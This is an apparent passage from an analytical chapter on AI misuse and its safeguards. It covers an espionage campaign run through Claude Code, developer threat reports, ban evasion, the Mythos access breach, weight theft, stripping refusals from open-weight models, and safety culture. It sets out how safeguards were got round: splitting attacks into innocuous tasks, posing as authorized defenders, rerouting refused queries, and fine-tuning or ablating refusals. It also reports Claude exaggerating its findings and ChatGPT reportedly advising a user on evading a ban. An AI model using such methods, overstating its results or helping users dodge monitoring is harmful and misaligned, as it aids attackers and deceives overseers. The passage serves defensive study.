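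The operators chose about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in a system that divided each attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also pretended that the work was authorized and defensive, which persuaded Claude to do things that Anthropic trains it to refuse.

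Claude mapped the targets' networks, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved from one system to another, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Human operators also decided when to use stolen passwords on sensitive systems and which data to take.

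Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs for testing security. Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, which slowed the operators down. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic then investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. An early ban limits the damage from the intrusions, but it warns the attackers and may keep the developer from finding more accounts and victims.

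Anthropic gave no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group operated before anyone noticed. That length of time would be a better measure of the monitoring's quality than the ten days.

Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account when it came out. The company named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other security teams could have checked against their own records. It did not explain how it had traced the group to the Chinese state, or how it had calculated the 80 to 90% figure from request volumes and activity patterns. Hackers probably did use Claude to automate intrusions, since Anthropic had little to gain from inventing a failure of its own safeguards, but the attribution and the percentage rest on Anthropic's word. Anthropic's September 2026 report did include indicators for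 several of the groups it described.

### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publish threat reports about misuse they have found. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in under two years (OpenAI, 2025). *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) adds seven cases: four covert influence operations, two scams, and one in which users, probably Chinese, gathered information about people in the United States and drafted emails that looked like attempts to manipulate them.

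Most of OpenAI's later cases also concerned propaganda. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably came from China. In August, OpenAI banned a Russian group that had promoted a fake index of national "sovereignty" (Paganini, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, 2026).

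In October, OpenAI reported that another Russian operation had set up a fake think tank in Latin America and hired local researchers who apparently didn't know who they were working for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that politicians in several countries had responded to its stories, which made it the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that reached the second-highest level on a scale of impact. An Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under seven invented bylines.

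The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, and only a minority of their work involved generating fake material. An outside expert quoted in WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) thought that using it for these reports had helped OpenAI catch them.

Google's reporting on AI misuse draws on its responses to break-ins at other companies and on misuse of its own model, Gemini. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described how AI had made attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. By May, the group was describing "industrial-scale" use. Google also reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet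 know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

Anthropic's report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the copying of its models. The table shows some of the attackers and weapons developers.

| Group | Targets or project | What Claude contributed |
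|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Ran much of the phishing and rebuilt malware when security products detected it |
| Chinese-speaking hackers, including two undergraduates | About 50 organizations | Searched continuously for software flaws, with more than a dozen possible unknown ones in a month |
| A suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters | About 200 customers of one software company | Did nearly all the work of extracting access credentials |
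| One French-speaking activist | European parties, media and think tanks | Helped develop a new attack that worked on at least four websites |
| Engineers in Yemen | A guided rocket and longer-range missiles | Wrote and tested guidance software |

It is harder to say whether the models gave these people new abilities or just made them faster. In 2025, OpenAI saw attackers using AI to speed up familiar methods without gaining new offensive capability. Anthropic now thinks that attackers no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks. The best evidence for this is the activist's campaign, which he ran alone and which Anthropic thinks would have needed a skilled team until recently.

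Other cases fit the older view better. One of the two undergraduates had already interned at a security company. The weapons developers had expertise and hardware before they used Claude, and the Yemeni engineers' rocket test seems to have failed. Anthropic judged that a researcher planning bird flu experiments had received mainly clerical help, because its safeguards had confined him to weaker models.

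None of these cases has a comparison group, so nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without AI. There is fairly strong evidence that AI helped them work faster and at a larger scale. The evidence that it gave them new abilities comes mostly from cyberattacks, and it depends on investigators' judgements of how skilled the attackers were.

### What the reports leave out

Threat reports include only the misuse that a developer has noticed, so the most careful attackers are the least likely to appear in them. For example, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. That could mean that the safeguards and restricted access worked, that attackers preferred models that were easier to misuse, or that Anthropic missed some attackers.

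Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic acknowledged that its published cases are notable rather than typical. Without the total number of investigations, a reader can't tell whether more published cases mean more misuse, better detection or a longer report. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it banned in the October operations.

Claims about the damage are also unreliable, because they often come from the attackers. In the February report, OpenAI estimated that a romance scam run from Cambodia probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but it could not verify the takings the scammers discussed. The Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved.

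Developers could estimate how much misuse they miss by comparing the results of two detection methods. Suppose automated alerts find 40 groups of attackers in a year, human investigators working separately find 30, and 12 groups are found by both. The investigators found 12 of the 40 groups that the alerts found, or 30%. If the 30 groups they found are also 30% of all groups, there were 100 groups in total. The two methods together found 58, so they missed 42. The true total would probably be higher, because an attacker careful enough to evade one method is more likely to evade the other.

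### When to tell the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. About 25 others were injured. The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting* reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems detected that she might be misusing it to further violence. The Wall Street Journal's sources said she had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the police.

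OpenAI decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account to the police. Its policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" for a report, and the company judged that the account did not show one (quoted in CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). OpenAI defended the high threshold by saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that reporting users raises privacy concerns. It contacted the police after the shooting.

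False alarms are a serious concern. As with classifiers and identity checks, most people flagged would be harmless, because so few users are planning an attack. Some would be novelists, and others would be people in distress who might stop talking to anyone if the police came.

However, requiring an imminent risk loses much of the benefit of noticing someone early, because a person eight months away from an attack will rarely seem about to commit one. Police may also know things that make a vague warning more worrying. According to a headline carried in *OpenAI updates alarm systems after murder suspect’s ChatGPT use* (Lee, 2026), the suspect had a history of police visits to her home. An officer could have considered that history alongside OpenAI's information, although nobody can know whether this would have prevented the shooting.

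She also evaded the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, prioritize the most dangerous ones, strengthen its rules for contacting the police and set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement. The letter still referred to conversations that show "an imminent and credible risk". If OpenAI continues to require both conditions, a similar account could again fail to meet the threshold for contacting the police.

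British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the company should have warned the police. The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The Yeshiva World's *OPENAI SUED* (2026) reported that the suit also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The court could decide whether a developer has a duty to warn the public, which OpenAI had so far decided through its own policy.

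The journalist Mark Follman then published some of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT and described them in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026). ChatGPT had reportedly given her tips on avoiding another ban (MobileSyrup, *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter*, 2026). The Canadian government said the report raised "serious questions", and Follman was still seeking answers from OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026). If the report is right, ChatGPT helped a user evade the monitoring meant to catch her.

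### Users who return and records that nobody keeps

Bans often delay misuse only briefly. The operator of the platform for life-science researchers regained access to Claude within days of Anthropic's action. Within weeks, he was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. He also changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because he presented it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Banned users also keep the work they have already completed. Anthropic has evidence that the Yemeni engineers had already built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

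The platform's users continued to reach Claude through companies with zero data retention. A classifier can still check their requests as they arrive, but investigators can't compare a suspicious request with earlier ones. Anthropic concluded that developers can offer advanced biological capabilities safely only if they retain some data and know more about users and their institutions.

Resellers cause a different problem, because many people may be using one account. Anthropic found a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Opus 5 to write a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. An investigator reviewing that account would see a mix of unrelated work instead of one person's project. Legitimate cloud platforms can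 also reduce what a developer sees, since the cloud company deals with the customer and may hold the records.

An attacker using a stolen access key can be hard to tell apart from the honest customer who owns it. The French-speaking activist ran his campaign for a month on other people's keys, switching between them so that his requests blended in with the owners' normal use. Monitoring can catch this if the account's behaviour changes noticeably, but if a company's own staff test security systems, its account activity might look much the same before and after the theft.

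More thorough monitoring would help with some of these problems, but it would reduce privacy, sometimes for people who are not the developer's own customers. When Anthropic investigated Moonshot, a Chinese AI company that had secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic saw working passwords from Chinese companies and camera records of a man under surveillance. Moonshot's customers thought they were using a different company's model and had never agreed to let Anthropic see their requests.

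Investigators can also suspect people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic withheld the names of the biologists in its report because it did not claim they intended harm and did not want to endanger them. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### What developers tell one another

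When attackers use models from several developers, each developer sees only part of the evidence. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. Anthropic gave those companies the relevant details, and did the same when weapons developers were using other platforms.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, provides a more formal channel. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The threat reports don't include how many warnings a developer received or how many accounts it banned as a result, so it is hard to judge from them how well such sharing works.

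Developers can fairly easily justify sharing technical details with each other, such as the address of a criminal's server. Sharing a banned user's name is riskier, because one developer's mistake could then shut an innocent person out of several services. But if developers share nothing about the people behind the accounts, an attacker banned by one developer can open an account with another.

Even if developers cooperated completely, they would not detect misuse of models that attackers run on their own computers. In one of OpenAI's cases from February, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports also described a wider effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake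 accounts and locally run AI models, many of them Chinese. OpenAI learned about this only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the reports.

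## Ways around the controls: vendors, insiders, theft and published weights

Refusals, identity checks and account monitoring apply to a developer's customers. An attacker can avoid some or all of these controls by using the access of someone who works with the developer, stealing the model's weights, or downloading a similar model that another developer has published.

### The Mythos breach

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to the selected partners of Project Glasswing. A small group of outsiders began using it on the day of the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation. The group met in a private Discord channel.

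One member of the group worked for a contractor and had permission to use Anthropic's models and software to evaluate them, as TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* explains. The group combined this access with information from a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that also handles data for AI developers. That information and their knowledge of Anthropic's earlier models let them guess where Mythos was online.

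The breach at Mercor also began with a supplier. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces it to LiteLLM, an open-source tool. One group of hackers compromised LiteLLM, and another then used it to get into Mercor. Even perfect vetting of every Glasswing partner by Anthropic would not have prevented any of this.

The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and nobody has reported an attack. Its members said they only wanted to test the model. According to Tom's Hardware, they kept to simple tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. That would be a good way to avoid detection, because account monitoring mostly checks for suspicious requests.

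Anthropic confirmed the day after Bloomberg's report that it was investigating. It had found no sign of a breach outside the vendor's environment or a compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a full account since then, so outsiders can't tell how much the group used Mythos or whether Anthropic had noticed before journalists contacted it. Its threat report in September found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos. That fits the group's story, but it isn't independent evidence because it comes from the company that had the breach.

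Authorization, which determines what a person may use, failed. Authentication, which establishes who that person is, worked because the contractor's credentials were genuine. But the group had to guess the model's location, which suggests that the contractor was never meant to have access to Mythos and that the environment relied partly on outsiders not knowing where the model was. If every request had been checked against a list of people approved for Mythos, knowing the location would not have given the group access.

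Suppose 200 people at a developer's vendors hold credentials, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of misusing or losing them. (Both figures are invented.) The chance of at least one breach of the restricted model in a year is about 63% if all 200 people's credentials can open it, and about 5% if only ten people's can.

### What changes when someone steals the weights

Mythos stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off, so Anthropic could end the group's access. It could not cut off someone who had copied the weights. Classifiers are separate programs on the developer's servers, and bans apply to accounts, so neither restrains a thief who runs the model himself. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and he can remove them with further training. He can also pass copies to others or publish them.

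Someone who steals a model's weights still needs hardware to run them, which for the largest models means several expensive processors. This would stop an individual with a grievance, but not a state or a well-funded criminal group.

Model weights are somewhat easier to protect from theft because the files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 10 megabits a second, copying takes more than nine days, during which someone may notice. The servers can still send answers to users under such a limit because the answers are tiny compared with the weights. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had adopted limits of this kind.

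RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 ways to steal model weights and set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a developer at that level could probably stop.

| RAND security level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
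| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND recommended keeping copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, letting fewer people access the weights, running a programme against insider threats, and hiring outsiders to try to steal the weights. It judged that level 5 was not yet achievable and would need new research and help from governments.

Developers have mostly committed to the middle of this scale or below it. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 recommends roughly security level 2 for a model that reaches its first CBRN uplift level, although the framework defines such a model as one that could add severe expected harm. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a standard aimed at criminal groups and other capable non-state attackers. The standard did not cover state attackers, or insiders who were highly skilled or worked for a state.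 OpenAI's framework lists security measures without using RAND's scale.

Insiders are the hardest part of level 3, because engineers can't maintain a model without working on the systems that hold it. A company can require two people to approve any access to the weights, so that one angry employee would need an accomplice to steal them. It can also log what staff do, but the insiders who run the logging system may be able to tamper with it.

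Outsiders rarely get to check these claims, and one recent test is only mildly reassuring. In October 2026, researchers at the company Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They saw some sales, personnel and IT data, including messages between staff. Anthropic said that nobody had reached the weights, source code or customer conversations. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the route the same day.

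The weights are held on a different system from the office network, and it isn't clear whether Cathedral tried to go further. But real thieves often start in office systems too, because staff messages can show who has access to what. So the test is evidence that an attacker could complete the first stage of a theft quickly, with an AI agent doing much of the work. It doesn't show how hard the later stages would be.

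A month later, Anthropic postponed training its next model, partly to strengthen security. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions new computing systems to protect weights from theft. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters of computers, has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is gradually replacing other companies' software with its own. Replacing outside software addresses the kind of weakness that exposed Mercor. The 18,000 fixes could reflect unusual diligence or an unusually large backlog, and Anthropic hasn't said how many of the flaws could have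 given an attacker access to the weights.

### Why safeguards don't survive publication

Anyone can download an open-weight model. As with stolen weights, the only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

Those refusals are easy to remove because of how developers add them. During its main training, a model learns biology, chemistry and programming from trillions of words. Refusal training comes afterwards, uses far less data, and changes how the model responds to dangerous requests while leaving most of its knowledge in place. A user can therefore restore the earlier behaviour by training the model further on examples in which it complies.

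Undoing a model's safety training takes very little effort. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, with less than 20 cents of computing, removed much of its safety training. They used OpenAI's own service for retraining the model on customers' data. OpenAI could respond by screening that data, but the developer of an open-weight model never sees what its users train on.

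*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, gives a reason for this fragility. The researchers compared the activations (the internal numbers that a probe reads) of 13 open-weight chat models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model, a single pattern in these numbers largely controlled whether the model refused. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the model stopped refusing but kept most of its other abilities.

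Developers also can't repair a model after people have downloaded it. They can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation by the research group FAR.AI, points out that once a jailbreak for an open-weight model circulates, unskilled users can keep using it indefinitely.

A developer that wants to know how dangerous an open-weight model could become has to modify it as a malicious user might. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years. It trained the model to be as good as possible at biology and cyberattacks, and concluded that even this version stayed below its High capability threshold. If a model crossed the threshold in such a test, no safeguard could reliably bring it back below.

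### How far tamper resistance has come

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. Tamirisa and colleagues published an early method in 2024, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker who retrains the model, then adjusted the original weights so that the simulated attack would work less well. In simplified form, they looked for weights θ that minimize

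average over attacks A of harm(A(θ)) + λ × loss of usefulness(θ)

A(θ) is the weights after an attack, and λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for protection. The resulting models withstood hundreds of steps of retraining in the researchers' tests.

The weakness is that the average covers only the attacks the researchers thought of. Later the same year, Qi, Wei and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the attack could defeat such defences. A real attacker can try many variations in private and needs only one to work.

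Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier methods withstood. Filtering did not harm the models' other abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, which an attacker with the right papers could supply.

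The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 300 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations (6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million). One modern processor doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish in under nine hours. Computing power therefore won't stop an attacker who wants to go beyond what the researchers tested. The main obstacle is finding good text to train on, which is harder for a lone amateur than for a state.

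As described earlier, dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity is much harder to remove without damaging the model. Alibaba and Tencent have nevertheless released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. How long the reduction would survive retraining is uncertain, because ordinary programming data teaches many of the same skills.

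As of late 2026, filtering can make an open-weight model less useful to a novice who wants biological help, but no published method seems able to keep a highly capable model from helping a skilled attacker who has good data.

### What a few months' lead is worth

How much this matters depends on how capable the published models are. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, AISI estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Once an open-weight model catches up, people can turn to it as they would to the provider with the weakest controls, but nobody can tighten the controls on weights that have already been published.

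A closed developer's restriction therefore buys a few months, and in cybersecurity their value depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. Suppose that defenders using the restricted model fix half of the remaining flaws in each period shown in the first column. The table shows how many would be left when an equally capable open-weight model arrived. (The repair speeds are invented.)

| Time to fix half of the remaining flaws | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
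|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 9% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

The delay helps fast defenders much more than slow ones. A browser that updates itself might benefit a great deal. A hospital with old equipment could benefit little, because it has to wait for the manufacturer's update and then find a time to install it. Installing updates faster would help that hospital more than an extra three months of lead.

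The same few months help much less in biology. Nobody can patch the human immune system, and developing a vaccine or getting every DNA supplier to screen its orders usually takes longer than seven months. A delay still means fewer attackers have access while it lasts, but the world isn't much better defended when it ends.

The lag is an average of past experience, and AISI cautioned that it may not hold for the latest jumps in cyber capability. Distillation could shorten it, and theft would eliminate it.

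Restrictions also become less useful as open-weight models catch up, while the burden on honest users stays the same. If anyone can download a model that writes a certain kind of exploit, a developer that refuses the same request mainly inconveniences defenders. Developers therefore have reason to relax some restrictions a few months after imposing them, if they first check what the open-weight models can do.

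### The case for publishing weights

Publishing weights has large benefits, including some for safety. Arditi and colleagues could study refusal only because they could look inside the models. Outsiders checking how well a closed model refuses must usually rely on the developer's own tests or on testers it has chosen. With open weights, any competent researcher can check, and the developer can't stop the study or delay the results.

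Open-weight models also help defenders whom developers leave out. A small company can run one on its own computers without completing a long application, buying a paid plan or sending anyone descriptions of its unfixed flaws. It also keeps its access if a supplier changes its terms or a government intervenes. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, similarly argues that customizable open models complement closed ones and reduce dependence on any single point of failure.

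Open weights also limit the concentration of power discussed earlier. No outside body of the kind Shevlane proposed controls the access schemes for closed models, so for now open weights are the most practical check on the companies that run those schemes.

Supporters and critics of publishing model weights disagree most about whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. The answer probably differs by field. In cybersecurity, millions of organizations have systems to defend, and many of them could use a strong model to do it. In biology, relatively few people need unrestricted help with dangerous viruses, and one successful attack could be catastrophic. The case for publishing weights is therefore much weaker for a model with strong virology skills than for one skilled only at finding software flaws.

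Scientists lose little if a developer waits a few months before publishing a model's weights. Much research on refusals, for instance, doesn't need the newest model. Waiting also keeps the developer's options open, because it can't take the weights back once it has published them.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing its strongest models

DeepSeek became prominent by letting people download its models. In 2025, it acknowledged in a paper that sharing them could create risks of misuse, and it advised other developers who used them to adopt comparable controls, tech360.tv reported. It had also tested its models for severe risks but kept the findings private, according to South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*.

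On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy under which it may withhold the weights of its strongest future models. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones and assigns it a separate level in each area (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the conditions in detail.

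| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier reference models | Analysis of how close the model comes to DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards, possibly a staged release, and approval by an internal committee |
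| L3 | At or above the frontier | The L2 conditions, plus a documented safety margin below the red lines |

DeepSeek assesses the downloadable model separately from the website and API. It could therefore offer a model as a service while keeping the weights private, which would be structured access in Shevlane's sense. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not closed any model or given up on open weights.

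DeepSeek will switch off its online service's filters when it tests any model it might publish. It also prefers safeguards that keep working after release. Both rules are sensible, but switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, and a determined user would remove those too. DeepSeek would get a better idea of the worst case by retraining its own model to be dangerous and testing the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

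The ceiling for L1 also rises whenever another company publishes a stronger model. DeepSeek can then release a more dangerous model than before with only the ordinary assessment. This is the problem described earlier, in which each release adds little risk to the last but the total keeps growing. DeepSeek partly addresses it by recording a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, though it isn't clear what total would lead it to withhold an L1 model.

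L3, the strictest rule, may rarely apply. If DeepSeek's models stay several months behind the frontier, most of its flagships will fall under L2, where a committee can approve publication. L3 would matter most if DeepSeek caught up, or if one of its models matched the frontier in a single field such as cybersecurity.

Even at L3, DeepSeek decides for itself whether the margin is large enough. It says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still developing. 程 considers how to quantify the margin an open question. DeepSeek disclosed more than before in November, when 安远AI, a safety organization it had commissioned, released an independent assessment of one version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That was unusual in China. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites an October analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety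 results for only about 31 (3.6%) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

Withholding weights also gives DeepSeek the new task of protecting them from thieves and dishonest employees, since a company that publishes its best model has little to lose from theft. DeepSeek promises security measures against unauthorized access and theft but has not publicly committed to a RAND security level.

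DeepSeek's committee for approving releases has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. It can invite outside experts when needed. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Some of the committee's members have the job of getting models to users, and they would have to help decide whether to withhold one.

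## Safety culture: why the same controls hold in one company and decay in another

A committee such as DeepSeek's can withhold a model only if its members are willing to say no and the rest of the company accepts their decision. Most other controls depend on people in the same way. Two developers can start with the same classifier and access policy, and a year later one may still enforce both while the other has dozens of exceptions that nobody remembers approving. Researchers who study industrial accidents attribute much of such differences to safety culture.

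### From Chernobyl to high-reliability organizations

The idea of safety culture comes from the nuclear industry. Experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, in their report on the Chernobyl accident. In 1991 they defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that ensure nuclear safety gets the attention it deserves "as an overriding priority".

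The definition includes organizations because careful individuals are not enough. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how officials postponed a safety test at Chernobyl for many hours so that the reactor could keep powering nearby factories, which had end-of-quarter quotas to meet. The late shift then ran the test without recognizing how hazardous the reactor's condition had become.

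Other researchers studied organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, that ran dangerous technology with few accidents, and called them high-reliability organizations. People in them investigate small irregularities instead of tolerating them, check one another's work, and look for faults in the system before blaming a colleague. In one well-known story, a sailor on a US aircraft carrier reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck. Aircraft in the air had to land elsewhere, and the next day his commanders praised him in front of the crew.

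An engineer at an AI developer might discover that she left a classifier switched off over a weekend. She is more likely to report the mistake if she expects to be thanked for it, and the company can then search the weekend's traffic for misuse. If she expects to lose her bonus, she may quietly switch the classifier back on.

### Challenger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-known account of how a safety norm decays. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to reach them, but on several flights it did and eroded the rubber. Engineers recorded the damage openly, but each time the shuttle returned safely they became more confident that some erosion was acceptable. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the problem, then waived it six times in a row.

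On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's boosters argued against launching the next morning because cold could stop the O-rings from sealing. Managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which breaches of a safety norm come to seem normal because no disaster has followed. She found that the people who approved the launch believed it was safe. In the amoral calculator model, by contrast, managers know they are breaking a safety norm and decide that the benefit is worth it.

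The shuttle's 24 safe flights before that morning were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would still have been about a 38% chance that all 24 returned safely.

### How a temporary exemption becomes permanent

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that four mechanisms from research on such failures are all at work in AI companies. A hypothetical case shows how each could weaken a control against misuse. A developer's biology classifier keeps interrupting a drug company's vaccine researchers, who have a deadline in six weeks. The developer reasonably switches the classifier off for that customer until the deadline.

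Production pressure is the incentive to remove whatever slows the work down. When the six weeks end, the researchers ask to keep the exemption, and the salesman responsible for the contract supports them. He asks the safety team for evidence that the customer has misused the model. The team has none, so the exemption stays. At first the customer had to justify the exemption, but now the safety team has to justify ending it. Barkett and colleagues describe the same reversal at NASA, where the people urging caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

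Past success can also give false assurance. After three years without an incident, the exemption looks proven. Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer had thought it equally likely that the exemption carried a 1% or a 5% yearly chance of serious misuse. Three quiet years would happen 97% of the time in the first case and 86% in the second, so they should raise the developer's confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 53%. Engineers could inspect eroded O-rings after a flight, whereas a developer may never notice that someone has misused an account. Misuse is also deliberate, unlike damage from cold weather, and attackers look for accounts with fewer safeguards.

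Structural secrecy means the ordinary division of labour keeps information from the people who need it. The salesman knows that the drug company has given access to a contractor abroad. The monitoring team sees unusual requests at night, but its notes mark the account as exempt. The executives see a monthly chart of blocked requests that leaves out exempt accounts. All of them have done their jobs honestly, but none knows enough to be worried. Barkett and colleagues find a similar problem behind the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had got used to handling small faults without reporting or analysing them.

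The last mechanism, erosion of independent oversight, affects the outsiders who might have caught the problem. The developer hires a testing company and gives it an account with the standard safeguards. The testers report that the classifier works, which is true of the account they tested. They don't ask whether other accounts are exempt, because they have worked with the developer for years and hope to do so again. Before the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. When some of the regulator's engineers objected, their managers overruled them.

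Exemptions also accumulate. A developer that grants one a week and never ends any has 52 after a year. If each one expires after 13 weeks unless someone presents new evidence for keeping it, and few people do, the developer will have about 13 at any time. With an expiry date, the person who wants the exemption has to justify it again, so the limit works even when the safety team is afraid to argue with the sales department.

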